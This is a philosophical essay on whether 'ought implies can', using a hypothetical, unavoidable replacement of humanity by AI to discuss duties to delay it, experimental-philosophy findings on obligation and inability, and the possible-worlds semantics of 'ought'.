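An engineer might object to the last item that if she turned down the job, somebody else would take it and the work would go just as fast. She may be right, in which case she cannot keep the work from going faster and has no duty to do so. But she can still avoid speeding it up herself, so the principle does not excuse her if she has a duty to do that. Whether she has this duty depends on whether people have reason to avoid taking part in something bad when their refusal changes nothing else. Moral philosophers disagree about that, but their disagreement is not about ability.

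A duty to try may also remain. Kahn discusses Meg, who runs to pull a child out of the road, but an unforeseeable cramp makes the rescue impossible. Kahn thinks she had no duty to rescue the child, because she couldn't, but did have a duty to try, because she mistakenly believed she could. Similarly, if replacement is unavoidable but governments have good grounds to think they can prevent it, they may have a duty to try. This duty is much harder to defend once they know they will fail.

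"Ought implies can" sets a condition that a duty has to meet. It does not establish any of these duties, because people can do many things that they have no duty to do. A duty to postpone replacement, for example, also requires a reason to think that postponing it would be good.

### A delay of ten years

Suppose AI will replace humanity in 2040 if governments do nothing. If the governments that control the supply of advanced chips sign an agreement by the end of 2030, the replacement will happen in 2050 instead. Nothing can delay it beyond 2050. Suppose also that each of these governments would sign and comply if the others did.

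Preventing AI from ever replacing humanity means preventing replacement both before 2050 and from 2050 onward. The governments can do the first but not the second, so by "ought implies can" they have no duty to do both, and therefore no duty to prevent replacement altogether. But they can still delay replacement until at least 2050, so the principle does not excuse them from doing that.

A doctor has no duty to cure a patient whose disease is incurable. But if a treatment would give her ten more years, nobody would conclude that he may withhold it because she is going to die of the disease anyway.

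Whether the governments have a duty to delay depends on how much good a ten-year delay would do overall. With about eight billion people alive, it would mean roughly eighty billion years of human life lived before the replacement instead of after it, ignoring births and deaths. If a year of life before the replacement is better than a year after it by v on average, the delay benefits those people by about eighty billion times v. The governments would then have to subtract the delay's downsides, including the expense of enforcing the agreement and any resulting delay in medical advances.

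A successionist may think v is negative, because people would live better under a wise AI than they do now, or may want to count the AI successors who would miss ten years of existence. If that is right, the delay is a harm, and the governments may even have a duty to hurry. The principle doesn't support either side.

If the governments do not sign by the end of 2030, they are in the same position as Adams at 11.45. Any duty to bring about the delay has ended, but they may be to blame for the ten lost years. They also have until 2040 to influence how the people who live through the replacement will be treated.

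## Objections to the principle, and what experiments found

Suppose governments have a duty to delay the replacement of humanity, but they don't act until it is too late. "Ought implies can" then implies that their duty ends at the moment they fail to fulfill it. Critics think this cannot be right, because it seems to release people from a duty for neglecting it. They have collected many cases in which a person apparently ought to do something she can't. Since 2015, some of them have also asked members of the public about such cases.

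### Making oneself unable

Vranas defends the principle, but he opens one of his articles with a dialogue, which Bradley quotes, that makes it look ridiculous. A student promised to hand in a paper by 9 am but went to the movies instead of writing one. At 8:57 he asks his professor what he should do, and the professor tells him to hand in a paper by 9. The student answers that he can't, so he has no obligation to. Sinnott-Armstrong used a similar case in 1984. Adams, like Bassford's Savanna, goes to a film and so misses an appointment, and he knows beforehand that he will. If being unable to get there in time ends his duty, people can apparently get out of any promise by making it impossible to keep.

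Defenders answer that what a person ought to do can change over time. Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, sets out Michael Zimmerman's version of the principle, on which a person ought now to do something later only if it is now in her power to do it later. The evening before the deadline, the student could still write a paper and hand it in at nine, so he had a duty to. He broke that duty by staying out until it was too late to write anything. At 8:57 he no longer has the duty, but he is still to blame for breaking it, just as a man who burned a letter he had promised to post is still to blame for not posting it.

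Kühler finds it strange to say that someone can now do what she will only be able to do later. By the same reasoning, he thinks, a person who drives today could already drive, in a remote sense, when she was three. The example does little damage to Zimmerman's account, which requires some control, because a three-year-old has almost no control over whether she will ever drive. Kühler suggests a simpler rule, on which the person needs to be able to act only when the duty falls due. This rule has a worse problem, because the student can't hand in a paper at nine and so, on this rule, never had a duty to do so, even before he went out. It is then hard to see why he had to spend the evening writing.

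Kühler rejects the view that "ought implies can" is true because of what "ought" means, and offers the simpler rule only as the best version of that view. He thinks the principle answers a moral question, whether it would be fair or sensible to demand from people what they cannot do. This suggests treating the student's case differently. It would be unfair to demand a paper from someone who had spent the month in a coma, but not from the student who went to the movies. If inability cancels a duty only when the demand would be unfair, he might still have the duty.

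Zimmerman's reply still seems good enough. The professor can lower the student's mark, expect an apology and ask for the paper by Friday because of what the student did the night before. These responses don't depend on the student having had a duty, at 8:57, to produce a paper in three minutes.

### Roles, compulsions and dilemmas

Some objections don't depend on people having caused their own inability. Richard Feldman pointed to duties that come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and it sounds wrong to say that a teacher who is too incompetent to do so is free of that duty.

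Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does Ought Imply Can?*, distinguish the duties a role normally brings from the duties someone has at a particular moment. A playground safety worker's job includes clearing away broken glass, and it still does if he is suddenly paralysed. It doesn't follow that he has a duty to clear away the glass while he is paralysed. Likewise, "teachers ought to explain things clearly" describes the job and sets the standard by which a teacher who can't is bad at it. His own duty is to do something he can do, such as take lessons or find other work. "Governments ought to keep their citizens from losing control of the world" may be true in this way too. A government that couldn't do this would fall short of what people want governments for, without necessarily breaking a duty.

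According to Bradley, Vranas also discusses the objection that kleptomaniacs cannot refrain from stealing but still have an obligation to refrain. Much depends on how strong the compulsion is. Many people with an urge to steal can resist it on a given occasion, and those who can't may still be able to stay out of shops or see a doctor. If someone can do none of these things, it seems right to withdraw the claim that they have a duty not to steal, but keep the claims that the theft is bad for the shopkeeper and that the goods should be returned.

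Defenders of the principle have to be careful about what they count as part of "can". According to Elzein, Haji allows that ability may also require motivation and know-how. The more conditions ability has, the more duties the principle rules out. If ability required motivation, an AI company that didn't want to stop could claim that it was unable to, and therefore had no duty to.

Moral dilemmas raise a different difficulty. A lifeguard sees two people drowning so far apart that she can reach only one. She seems to have a duty to save each person. If two duties always add up to a duty to do both, then she ought to save both, which she can't. Someone who accepts "ought implies can" therefore has to deny either that she has both duties or that duties always add up in this way.

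Either denial is defensible. The usual response is that she has a very strong reason to save each swimmer, and a duty to save one of them. Her anguish afterwards is easy to understand even if she broke no duty, since someone died within sight of her. But critics can fairly object that she is likely to describe it differently, and say she failed the person she didn't reach.

The philosopher Lisa Tessman holds that some moral requirements stay binding even when nobody can meet them. This goes further than most claims about moral dilemmas. A lifeguard who can save either of two swimmers, but not both, could fulfil each supposed duty separately. People facing an unavoidable replacement could not prevent it whatever they gave up. An argument that they still have a duty to prevent it would therefore need Tessman's stronger claim, because the existence of dilemmas would not be enough.

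The stronger claim has some appeal in close relationships. A mother whose child is dying of an incurable disease may feel that she must save him, and it would be cruel and obtuse to tell her that she has no duty to because he can't be cured. But the remark could be obtuse even if it is true. She may be expressing how much the child matters to her, or a resolve to try anything, and neither implies that she has a duty to cure him.

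### Apologies, promises and excuses

Wesley Buckwalter argues that philosophers should also judge the principle as they would a theory, by the problems it creates elsewhere. He finds it in tension with seven areas of ethics, including moral dilemmas and roles, and thinks rejecting it would remove all seven problems.

One objection concerns apologies. A careful driver loses control in bad weather and kills someone. She ought to apologise, but if she couldn't have avoided the accident, the principle implies that she broke no duty in causing it. Buckwalter thinks a morally meaningful apology requires a duty that the person failed to fulfil. This is the weak point in his argument, because a passenger who treads on someone's foot when a train lurches can sincerely apologise even though neither person thinks he had a duty to avoid it. The driver may owe the family an apology because of what she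 did to them, and she is able to give one, as the principle requires.

Excuses are harder to assess. Suppose someone says, "I couldn't come because I was in hospital." On Buckwalter's reading, she admits that she was obliged to come and explains why she didn't. But she might equally be explaining why she was no longer obliged to come. Her words fit both readings, and her friend would forgive her on either.

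For promises, Buckwalter uses a puzzle by Julia Driver. These three claims can't all be true:

- Whoever promises to do something thereby has an obligation to do it.
- Nobody has an obligation to do what she can't do.
- People sometimes make promises they can't keep.

Buckwalter gives up the second claim, but a defender of the principle can instead give up the first, which needs exceptions anyway. For example, a promise that a robber extracts at gunpoint doesn't plausibly create an obligation. Someone who promises a delivery that turns out to be impossible may instead be obligated to warn the customer and return the money.

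Buckwalter also worries that the principle insults disabled people. If having duties is part of being a full moral agent, and inability removes duties, then people who can do less would seem to count for less. But a man who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, and nobody thinks less of him as a moral agent for that. His standing depends on his being able to have duties at all, and he has many others.

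In another case, from Michael Stocker, a man is about to pick up broken glass from a path that barefoot children use when some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. He can properly complain that they are keeping him from something he ought to do. His complaint is a problem for the principle only if "ought" refers to the time after he is tied up. While they are still tying the knots, he has the duty and they are taking away his ability to fulfil it. Citizens could make the same complaint about a company working to put AI beyond anybody's control, and "ought implies can" gives them no reason to withdraw it.

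Buckwalter is right that denying the principle would solve many problems at once. But defenders also answer nearly every case in the same way, by replacing the impossible duty with a possible one, such as a duty to warn, apologise, compensate or prepare. Those who deny the principle also need another explanation of why Jane, in Streumer's example, has no duty to travel back in time and prevent the crusades.

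### What people say when someone asks them

Experiments bear on the claim that "ought" implies "can" because of what "ought" means. In *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) explain the test with the word "bachelor". If "bachelor" implies "male", competent speakers who know that Pat isn't male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. Likewise, if "ought" implies "can", people who know that someone can't do something should deny that she ought to do it.

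Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments, each with 41 to 164 participants recruited online in the United States. In the first, Walter has promised to pick up Brown from the airport. Half of the 80 participants read that a serious car accident then left him physically unable to do so, and the other half read that clinical depression left him psychologically unable. Participants chose among four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% of those who read about the depression. The accident is the better test of the principle, because only 32% of those who read about the depression agreed that Walter was literally unable to go.

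In a later experiment, Buckwalter and Turri described a bystander with paralysed legs who sees a girl drowning. Of the people asked about moral obligation, 78% said that he was obligated to rescue her, but 74% of those asked about legal obligation said that he was not. This suggests that people weren't just ticking "obligated" out of habit. In another experiment, 97% of those asked about blame said that the injured Walter was unable to fetch Brown and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suspect that philosophers have mistaken "blame implies can", which people seem to accept, for "ought implies can".

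Kurthy and colleagues thought the wording of the answers had produced these results. Walter's story contains a promise followed by an accident, so someone could choose "obligated but not able" to mean that Walter was obligated until the accident and unable to go afterwards, which is what a defender of the principle would say. They tested this with 123 people. With the original wording, 88% chose that answer, which matched the original result. When the answer put the inability first, as "not able, but obligated", 47.5% chose it. When the options were "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", 5% chose the first.

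They then asked 43 new participants what they had meant by their answers. Among those who accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 31 had chosen "obligated but not able". Of these, 23 said they did *not* mean he was still under the obligation after the accident. This is the most telling result in the exchange because it comes from the people whose answers appeared to contradict the principle.

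Kurthy and colleagues then reran four of the stories with clearer questions and small changes that made the inability harder to doubt. The percentages below are the shares of participants who attributed a duty to someone unable to fulfil it.

| Story | Original questions | Clearer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, after a car accident, and his promise to fetch Brown | 80% | under 1% (1 of 127) |
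| A paralysed safety worker and the broken glass | 88% ("duty") to 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A suddenly paralysed bystander and a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the words "because he is unable" pushed people towards the second answer. They removed those words from the options for some participants in the broken-glass study, and 84% still said that the worker was not obligated. The minority who said that someone was still obligated often meant something compatible with the principle. Several thought that the lifeguard should at least *try* to save both swimmers, and about half of those who said that the paralysed bystander was obligated thought his paralysis was a fear he could overcome. A few did seem to reject the principle, including one who wrote that the obligation to save the girl "is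 still there" even though the man can't move.

All these stories involve people who are unable through no fault of their own. The first of three experiments in Chituc and colleagues' *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016) compared two versions of the story about Adams and Brown, who are to meet for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive from Adams's house. In one version, Adams leaves at 11:30 and his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both and rated, from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that at 11:45 "it is still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon". Most participants (68%) disagreed when the car broke down, but 60% agreed when he stayed at home. Henne and colleagues report that one participant commented, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to."

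The wording is a much less likely explanation here, because the statement gives a time and contains the word "still". Even so, a follow-up by Michael Hannon, described in Cohen's *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, suggests a similar confusion. Hannon repeated the version in which Adams stays at home, and 70% agreed with the statement. He then asked participants to choose a fuller description of their view. Of those who had agreed, 58% chose the answer that Adams ought *to have met* Brown and should have left earlier. So at most about 29% of all participants could have chosen the answer that he is obligated to do what is now impossible.

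Hannon's result isn't conclusive either. "Adams ought to have met Brown" is true on both views, so a participant could choose it as the better description without denying that the duty continues. Still, it shows that many of the original 60% may have been judging what Adams did earlier in the day.

Each side also attributes the other side's evidence to a bias. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that people who want to excuse someone may go too far and deny that the person had any duty. Cohen suggests that people who want to blame Adams for staying at home look for a duty he has broken. Chituc and colleagues tested whether "ought" follows ability or blame by asking 195 people about a blameless Adams whose car breaks down on the way to meet his employer on a train. Among participants who denied that he could keep his promise, judgements that he ought to keep it were weakly correlated with judgements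 of blame (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and hardly at all with judgements of ability (0.07). But when Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment in the same way, they found a correlation of 0.32 between "ought" and "can". Neither result is strong evidence, because both calculations leave out everyone who thought the agent could act and so only compare people who denied it more firmly with people who denied it less firmly.

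Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, ran a much larger study with 1,070 participants. A person on crutches boards a full train, and a seated passenger, who in some versions is asleep, doesn't give up his seat. Participants tended to agree that even the sleeping passenger ought to give it up. But they also tended to agree that he *could* give it up, presumably because he could wake up, though they agreed somewhat less firmly than when the passenger was awake. So the story doesn't test the principle well. Each participant also rated only one of the two statements, so no participant said both that the sleeper couldn't give up his seat and that he ought to.

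The study found that participants were more willing to say "you ought to" than "Alex ought to" when the passenger was asleep. Whether someone has a duty shouldn't depend on whether the story calls them "you" or "Alex", so Kissinger-Knox and colleagues doubt that such judgements can refute the principle. They think the experiments show only that the principle isn't intuitive, and that philosophers who rely on it have to argue for it.

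Turri (2017), in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, proposes a compromise in which people use "ought" both to describe responsibilities and to encourage others to fulfil them. Urging people to do what they can't is useless, but it can still be correct to describe them as responsible for doing it. Turri reports two experiments that support this. On his account, "governments ought to prevent replacement" could still correctly describe their responsibility after it had become useless as encouragement.

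Peter van Inwagen devoted a 2018 lecture, *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, to criticising the conclusion, which others had drawn from a 2016 survey, that non-philosophers reject the principle. He treated what such a survey implies about the principle's truth as a separate question. This is sensible, because people can be wrong about concepts they know. Many will say that a square isn't a rectangle, for example, even though they know both words. Vranas and Zimmerman, as Cohen notes, both hold that a truth about concepts can be far from obvious. But evidence that some people don't find the principle obvious would still undermine any defence of it that relies on everybody finding it obvious.

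Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that, when the question is clear, most people think someone has no duty to do what they can't do through no fault of their own. The experiments don't settle whether people think the same about those who caused their own inability.

### Those who made it unavoidable and those who had no say

Suppose that in 2029 a minister casts the deciding vote against a treaty that she knows is the last chance to prevent AI from replacing humanity in 2040. By 2035 nobody can prevent it. Someone might then accuse her of failing an obligation she still has to prevent the replacement, or might instead blame her for having become unable to prevent it.

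A defender of "ought implies can" rejects the first accusation and can accept the second in full. A critic who thinks people still have duties they have made themselves unable to fulfil accepts both, and so holds that the person accused is still in breach of her duty in 2035.

Cohen points out a problem with the critic's view. He takes Henne and colleagues to suggest that a person who is to blame for losing the ability to fulfil an obligation still has the obligation. But then a lifeguard who is to blame for being unable to save a child still has an obligation to save the child an hour after the child has drowned, which is hard to believe. The critic could reply that the duty lasts only until the deadline, which is 2040 for the minister, much as Adams's promise was for noon. That is more plausible, but it means the minister would stop being in breach just when the replacement took place,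 though she would still be to blame.

It makes little practical difference which view is right about the minister. Neither view requires her to prevent replacement in 2035, because she can't, but she is to blame on both. She is right when she says "It can't be stopped now", but that doesn't excuse her. Both views also allow that she owes repair, just as a person who missed an appointment on purpose owes more than one whose car broke down. She can't give people back the future she voted away, but she can tell the public what she knew and use whatever influence she has left to get better treatment for the people who will live through the replacement.

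Much depends on what she knew. If every adviser had told her, on good evidence, that she would have other chances, she would be closer to the Adams whose car broke down. Most real contributions to an unavoidable replacement would probably fall between these cases. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that people cannot stop superintelligence "at this point" may be right, but if so, that may be partly because of work he and people like him chose to do. How much blame they deserve for that work depends on what they could foresee and how much difference each of them made.

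Bystanders are the harder case for critics of the principle. A shopkeeper in Lima who never had a vote on the treaty and never worked on AI could have done nothing to prevent replacement. Stories about students who go to the movies don't apply to her, because she didn't cause her own inability. To show that she has a duty to prevent replacement, a critic needs the much stronger claim that people can have duties they were never able to fulfil.

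One of Buckwalter and Turri's experiments comes close to her situation. A girl is drowning, Michael is the only person nearby, and no human could swim fast enough to save her. Of the participants who read this version, 95% chose the statement that Michael ought to save the girl but isn't able to. But the alternatives stated that he "ought not" save her, which sounds as though saving her would be wrong. Buckwalter and Turri repeated a similar experiment, about a man with paralysed legs, using "does not have a duty" instead of "ought not", and more than 80% of participants still attributed a duty to him. Neither they nor Kurthy and colleagues, who used clearer questions, repeated the version in which no human could help. So the 95% is weak evidence that people think everyone can have a duty that nobody is able to fulfil.

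Even if the shopkeeper had such a duty, it couldn't guide her, and hardly anybody would blame her for failing in it. It also seems to add little to the claim that things would be better if humanity were not replaced. And it would place her among those at fault. If the minister and the companies decided her future without asking her, they owe repair to her and others, and she can say so without first accepting that she too has failed in a duty.

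## How an outcome can be worse when nothing better is available

Even if AI is going to replace humanity whatever anyone does, the shopkeeper in Lima may think it would be better if humans kept their place. The usual theory of what "ought" means separates which futures are possible from how good each of them is. Someone who objects that "better" makes no sense here, because no better future is available, is confusing the two.

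### Live worlds and a ranking

Linguists usually explain "ought" with an account that Angelika Kratzer developed from the 1970s on and updated in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The facts of a situation determine which worlds are under consideration. Ideals, such as laws, moral principles or somebody's goals, determine how those worlds rank from better to worse. "Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated" is true if she does so in all the best of those worlds.

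*Priority modality* (Kaufmann 2026) gives the usual definition of the ranking, on which one world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies. Suppose there are two ideals, that humans keep their place and that nobody dies in a struggle for control. If humans continue beside AI, the world satisfies both ideals. A peaceful replacement satisfies only the second, and a violent one satisfies neither. So continuation is better than peaceful replacement, which is better than violent replacement.

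This definition doesn't mention which worlds are live. The facts come in only afterwards, when we discard the worlds they exclude and look for the best of the rest. If L is the set of live worlds, then:

- "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every world in L that has no better world in L.
- "World u is worse than world v" is true if v is above u in the ranking, whether or not either world is in L.

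A cook who has run out of butter ought to use oil, even if butter would make a better cake. Discovering that there is no butter changes what she ought to do, but it doesn't make the oil cake any better.

The account shows that it makes sense to compare an unavoidable outcome with an impossible one, but which ranking is correct depends on which ideals are worth having. However, Finlay argues in *‘Ought’: Out of Order* that adding a ranking was a mistake, at least for normative uses of words like "ought". Even if he is right about the word, people can still compare futures.

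### Which worlds count as live

The idea that some uses of "ought" don't depend on ability is much older than Kratzer's account. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a narrow and a wider sense of the word in *The Methods of Ethics*. In the narrow sense, he could not conceive that he ought to do something he judged he could not do. In the wider sense, he sometimes judged that he ought to feel as a better man would feel, though he knew he could not directly produce the feeling by any effort of will. "Ought" in this wider sense refers to "an ideal or pattern", which he ought, in the narrow sense, to imitate as far as he could.

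Sidgwick also thought that his country's laws ought to be different, without implying that any individual could directly change them. This example supports applying the wider "ought" to an unavoidable replacement less well, because many people together can change a law. The example about feelings is closer to the case of replacement, and his remark about imitation shows that an unreachable ideal can still have practical consequences. If human control is good partly because it gives people a say in their own lives, those who cannot keep control may still have a duty to preserve as much of that say as they can.

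Sidgwick held that, in either sense of "ought," everyone who judges correctly about what ought to be must agree. If so, a successionist and a critic of succession cannot both be right about how the future ought to go, even if neither can affect it.

Bradley uses the live worlds to explain why "ought" sometimes implies "can" and sometimes doesn't. He compares "ought" to "tall". Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, is tall for a person but not for a basketball player, so whether it is true to call him tall depends on the conversation. In the same way, what people are using "ought" to do helps determine which worlds are live:

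| Sense of "ought" | What people use it for | Which worlds are live | Does it imply "can"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Saying how things would best be | The widest range, including worlds the agent can't bring about | No |
| Deliberative | Deciding what to do, or giving advice | Only worlds the agent can bring about | Yes |
| Blame-related ("hypological") | Praising or blaming | A range in between | Yes, unless the agent is to blame for being unable |

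The student who went to the movies is an example. If his professor tells him at 8:57 that he ought to hand in a paper by nine, she cannot sensibly be advising him, but she may be blaming him. This blaming sense of "ought" relies on the idea that people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their actions, and for what foreseeably follows from those results. The student could foresee that going to the movies would leave him unable to finish, and that he would then have no paper to hand in.

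The minister who knowingly voted to give up the last chance to prevent replacement is in a similar position. In 2035, "You ought to prevent it" is false as advice to her but can be true as blame. Said to the shopkeeper, it is false as blame too, because she did nothing to cause her inability to prevent replacement. The shopkeeper can still truly say that humans ought to keep their place, in the ideal sense of "ought".

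A common objection to accounts like this is that they imply people who seem to disagree really don't. If the professor and the student mean different things by "ought", their dispute should end once they explain what they mean. Bradley replies, in part, that they may be disagreeing about which worlds should count, which matters to someone who faces punishment. His reply fits arguments about AI fairly well. Suppose one person says that AI ought not to replace humanity and another answers that nobody can stop it. They may agree about every fact and about how good each future would be. If the first speaker was stating an ideal, the answer doesn't contradict her, though it may be a way of asking her to talk about what to do instead.

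Southwood (2016), in *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, also thinks different senses of "ought" explain why people are ambivalent about the principle, but he rejects the division into prescriptive and evaluative senses in favor of one into deliberative and blame-related senses. If he is right, it may be a mistake to give the ideal sense such a large role. But a person can still say that replacement would be worse without using the word "ought".

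### Three futures with numbers

A ranking shows which of two futures is better but not by how much. The amounts below are invented. The first column of numbers shows how a critic of succession might value three futures. A successionist might swap the top two values.

| Future | Critic's values | Successionist's values |
|---|---|---|
| Humans continue beside AI | 100 | 60 |
| Peaceful replacement | 60 | 100 |
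| Violent replacement | 10 | 10 |

Suppose governments can bring about whichever future they choose. On the critic's values, they ought to aim at continuation. If continuation then becomes impossible, they ought to aim at peaceful replacement instead, because its value of 60 is the highest they can still achieve. Peaceful replacement is still 40 worse than continuation, because losing the option of continuation changes what governments ought to do but not the value of either future.

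The successionist rates peaceful replacement at 100, 40 points above continuation. On these values, governments ought to aim at peaceful replacement from the start, and losing the option of continuation doesn't change that. Replacement is equally unavoidable on the successionist's values and the critic's, so its unavoidability can't be what makes it good or bad. The successionist and the critic each need some other reason for their ratings of 100 and 60.

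Once humanity's continuation is impossible, critics and supporters of replacement recommend the same thing. So if a critic spends the rest of her career working for a peaceful handover, that isn't evidence that she now thinks replacement is good.

Even while the best future is still possible, what people ought to do can differ from what would be best. Suppose governments can either guarantee a peaceful replacement or try for continuation and get a violent replacement if they fail. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its average value to the critic is 100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 90p. This is more than the 60 she assigns to a peaceful replacement only if p is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 55, so a critic who goes by averages should advise against it. She can consistently give this advice and still think continuation would be 40 better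 than a peaceful replacement.

### How a settled outcome comes out as obligatory

Now suppose that peaceful replacement becomes impossible too. Every live world, including the best ones, then contains a violent replacement, so the best-worlds account implies that AI ought to replace humanity violently. Neither the critic nor the successionist believes this, since both give that future a 10.

The same problem arises for anything that is true in every live world. It is also true in the best ones, so on this account it ought to be the case. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation and permission, similarly treats whatever is true in every acceptable world as obligatory. Logical truths are true in every world, so in this logic it is obligatory that either it is raining or it isn't. Vranas notes that philosophers who accept this result usually consider it harmless and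 like the simplicity it brings to the logic. But it isn't harmless if we consider only worlds that share our history, because then every past murder counts as obligatory too.

Conditionals raise the same difficulty, as Carr explains in *The If P, Ought P Problem* (2014). On Kratzer's account, "if" narrows the live worlds to those in which the if-clause is true. This makes "If AI replaces humanity, it ought to replace humanity" trivially true, however the worlds are ranked. *The inferential constraint and ifϕoughtϕ problem* gives the example "If John's stealing, he ought to be stealing", which sounds plainly false. But we can't solve the problem by giving up the narrowing altogether, because we need it for sentences like "If John's speeding, he ought to pay the fine", since John owes no fine in worlds where he drives slowly.

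A more tempting version of the mistake starts from the sensible advice that governments ought to bring about a peaceful replacement because continuation is impossible. *The Language of Reasons and Ought* explains why the best-worlds account supports a rule called Inheritance, under which, if p entails q and it ought to be that p, it also ought to be that q. If p is true in all the best worlds, and q is true in every world where p is, then q is true in all the best worlds. A peaceful replacement is a replacement, so by Inheritance, anyone who accepts the advice would be committed to saying that there ought to be a replacement.

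The critic can reject this conclusion because replacement still ranks below continuation. But it would be better to have a theory of "ought" that doesn't imply it.

### Obligations that nobody has

Vranas offers a principle under which settled outcomes can't be obligatory. He first argues that something can be obligatory without being obligatory for anyone. In one of his cases, the only judge in a town is severely allergic to dogs, so a regulation bans them from the courthouse, and the mayor appoints one person to enforce the ban. That person dies, and the mayor hasn't yet appointed another. The regulation is still in force, so it is obligatory that there be no dogs in the courthouse, but if a stray wanders in, nobody has an obligation to remove it. Vranas calls the absence of dogs impersonally obligatory.

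A sceptic may think this only means that a courthouse without dogs would be better. James Forrester takes a similar view of "There should be no more war". Vranas responds with a case about two parents whose daughters have swallowed the same poison. The director of an antidote centre has one dose and asks each parent for a $10,000 bribe. If only one parent pays, that parent's daughter gets the dose. If both or neither pay, the director chooses between the girls at random. The parents can't communicate.

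Bribing an official raises a daughter's chance of survival by 50 percentage points whatever the other parent does, so Vranas thinks each parent ought, all things considered, to pay. Yet it would be best if neither paid, because one girl would still get the dose, by a fair draw and without bribery. He also thinks it is obligatory that neither pays, although nobody has an obligation to bring that about.

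Vranas then changes the story so that the director asks for donations to a wasteful charity. It would still be best if neither parent paid, but this is no longer obligatory, because giving to a wasteful charity breaks no duty. If he is right, being obligatory is different from being best, even when nobody in particular has the obligation.

This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it makes the idea harder to apply to AI. Something, such as a law or a promise, has to require a future without replacement, even if that future would be best. Suppose only five developers can build a system that could take over from humans, and each promises never to build one. It is then obligatory that all five keep their promises, but no single developer is obliged to ensure that all five do, since each has promised only for itself.

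Vranas argues that impersonal obligations can remain even if nobody can bring about what they require. Suppose you have entered two marathons on the same day. One relative has promised that you will finish the morning race, and another has promised that you will finish the afternoon race. Either could keep their promise by giving you a performance-enhancing pill. But if you finished the first race, you would be too exhausted to finish the second, whatever anyone did. Vranas concludes that it is obligatory that you finish both, even though nobody can make this happen.

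The example is not fully convincing, because it combines two obligations into one. Vranas himself doesn't think obligations always combine this way, even when it is possible to fulfil them all, so a critic can say that it is obligatory that you finish each race but not that you finish both. The accountant's tax return is a better case, because a single regulation requires someone to file it and is still in force when nobody can file it any more.

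### When an outcome is settled

Vranas drops the condition that someone must be able to act and uses a much weaker one. Let H be the history of the world up to a time t, meaning all truths that are not about times after t. A proposition is settled at t if H logically entails it, historically possible at t if it is consistent with H, and historically contingent at t if both it and its negation are historically possible at t.

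It is settled today that the sun rose yesterday, but not that it will rise tomorrow, even if the past and the laws of nature together guarantee it. The laws also cover the future, so they are not part of the history up to today. This makes "settled" much stronger than "unavoidable". In the minister's story, nobody in 2035 can prevent replacement, but it isn't settled until it happens in 2040, even if someone forecasts it perfectly in 2035.

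Vranas leaves out the laws of nature on purpose. He thinks that even if the past and those laws together entailed that he would kill you tomorrow, he could still be obligated not to.

Vranas argues that whatever is obligatory at t must still be historically possible at t. He has three premises:

1. If P is obligatory at t, then P is obligatory at t given H.
2. If P is obligatory given H, then "P and H" is obligatory given H.
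3. If "P and H" is obligatory given H, then "P and H" is logically possible.

It follows that anything obligatory is consistent with history so far. The third premise assumes that a contradiction is never obligatory. The second is plausible because P and "P and H" are true in exactly the same worlds when we consider only worlds with our history.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Vranas supports it with the example of a soldier whose commander orders her at 5 pm to stand watch from midnight. At 6 pm, the commander adds that nobody has to stand watch if the alert ends before midnight. The alert ends at 8 pm, and from then on the soldier has no obligation to stand watch. At 7 pm it was already true that the alert would end before midnight, but this wasn't settled yet, so she still had the obligation.

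A critic could reply that the commander explicitly made an exception, and that a requirement without exceptions might not depend on history in this way. But another of Vranas's examples supports his conclusion without relying on the first premise. Suppose you must repay a loan in ten instalments, and you miss the first, which was due on Monday. If you were still obligated on Tuesday to pay all ten on time, you would be forbidden to pay the first one late, because paying it late is incompatible with paying all ten on time. Yet you clearly ought to pay it as soon as possible. It is more sensible to say that the obligation to pay all ten on time has ended.

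The same reasoning applies after a replacement. If it were still obligatory in 2045 that humans never lose their place, compensating them for losing it would be forbidden, because people can be compensated only for a loss that has happened. That would be perverse for anyone who thinks replacement is bad.

### The converse principle

To exclude settled replacement from what is obligatory, Vranas needs the converse principle that if P is obligatory at t, not-P must still be historically possible at t. He repeats the argument with "forbidden" in place of "obligatory" to show that whatever is forbidden must be historically possible. The converse principle follows because P is obligatory exactly if not-P is forbidden.

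This contradicts the principle, defended by Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer, that whatever is settled ought to be the case, unless their "ought" means something other than obligation. As a claim about obligation, the principle is hard to believe, because it implies that if you kill someone at 2 pm, it is obligatory ever afterwards that you kill them at some time.

On Vranas's view, once AI has replaced humanity, the replacement is neither obligatory nor forbidden. It doesn't follow that the replacement was permissible when people brought it about, and Vranas says it doesn't even follow that a settled outcome is permissible now.

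A similar condition would repair the best-worlds account for outcomes that are only unavoidable. Something would be what ought to be the case only if it is true in all the best live worlds and false in some other live world. Suppose continuation is impossible but governments can still choose between a peaceful replacement and a violent one. On the critic's values, it ought to be that the replacement is peaceful, because this is true in the best live worlds and false in the others. But it isn't the case that there ought to be a replacement, because there is one in every live world. The repair requires an exception to Inheritance, and Vranas accepts a similar one. He holds that if P is obligatory, so is anything P entails that isn't already settled.

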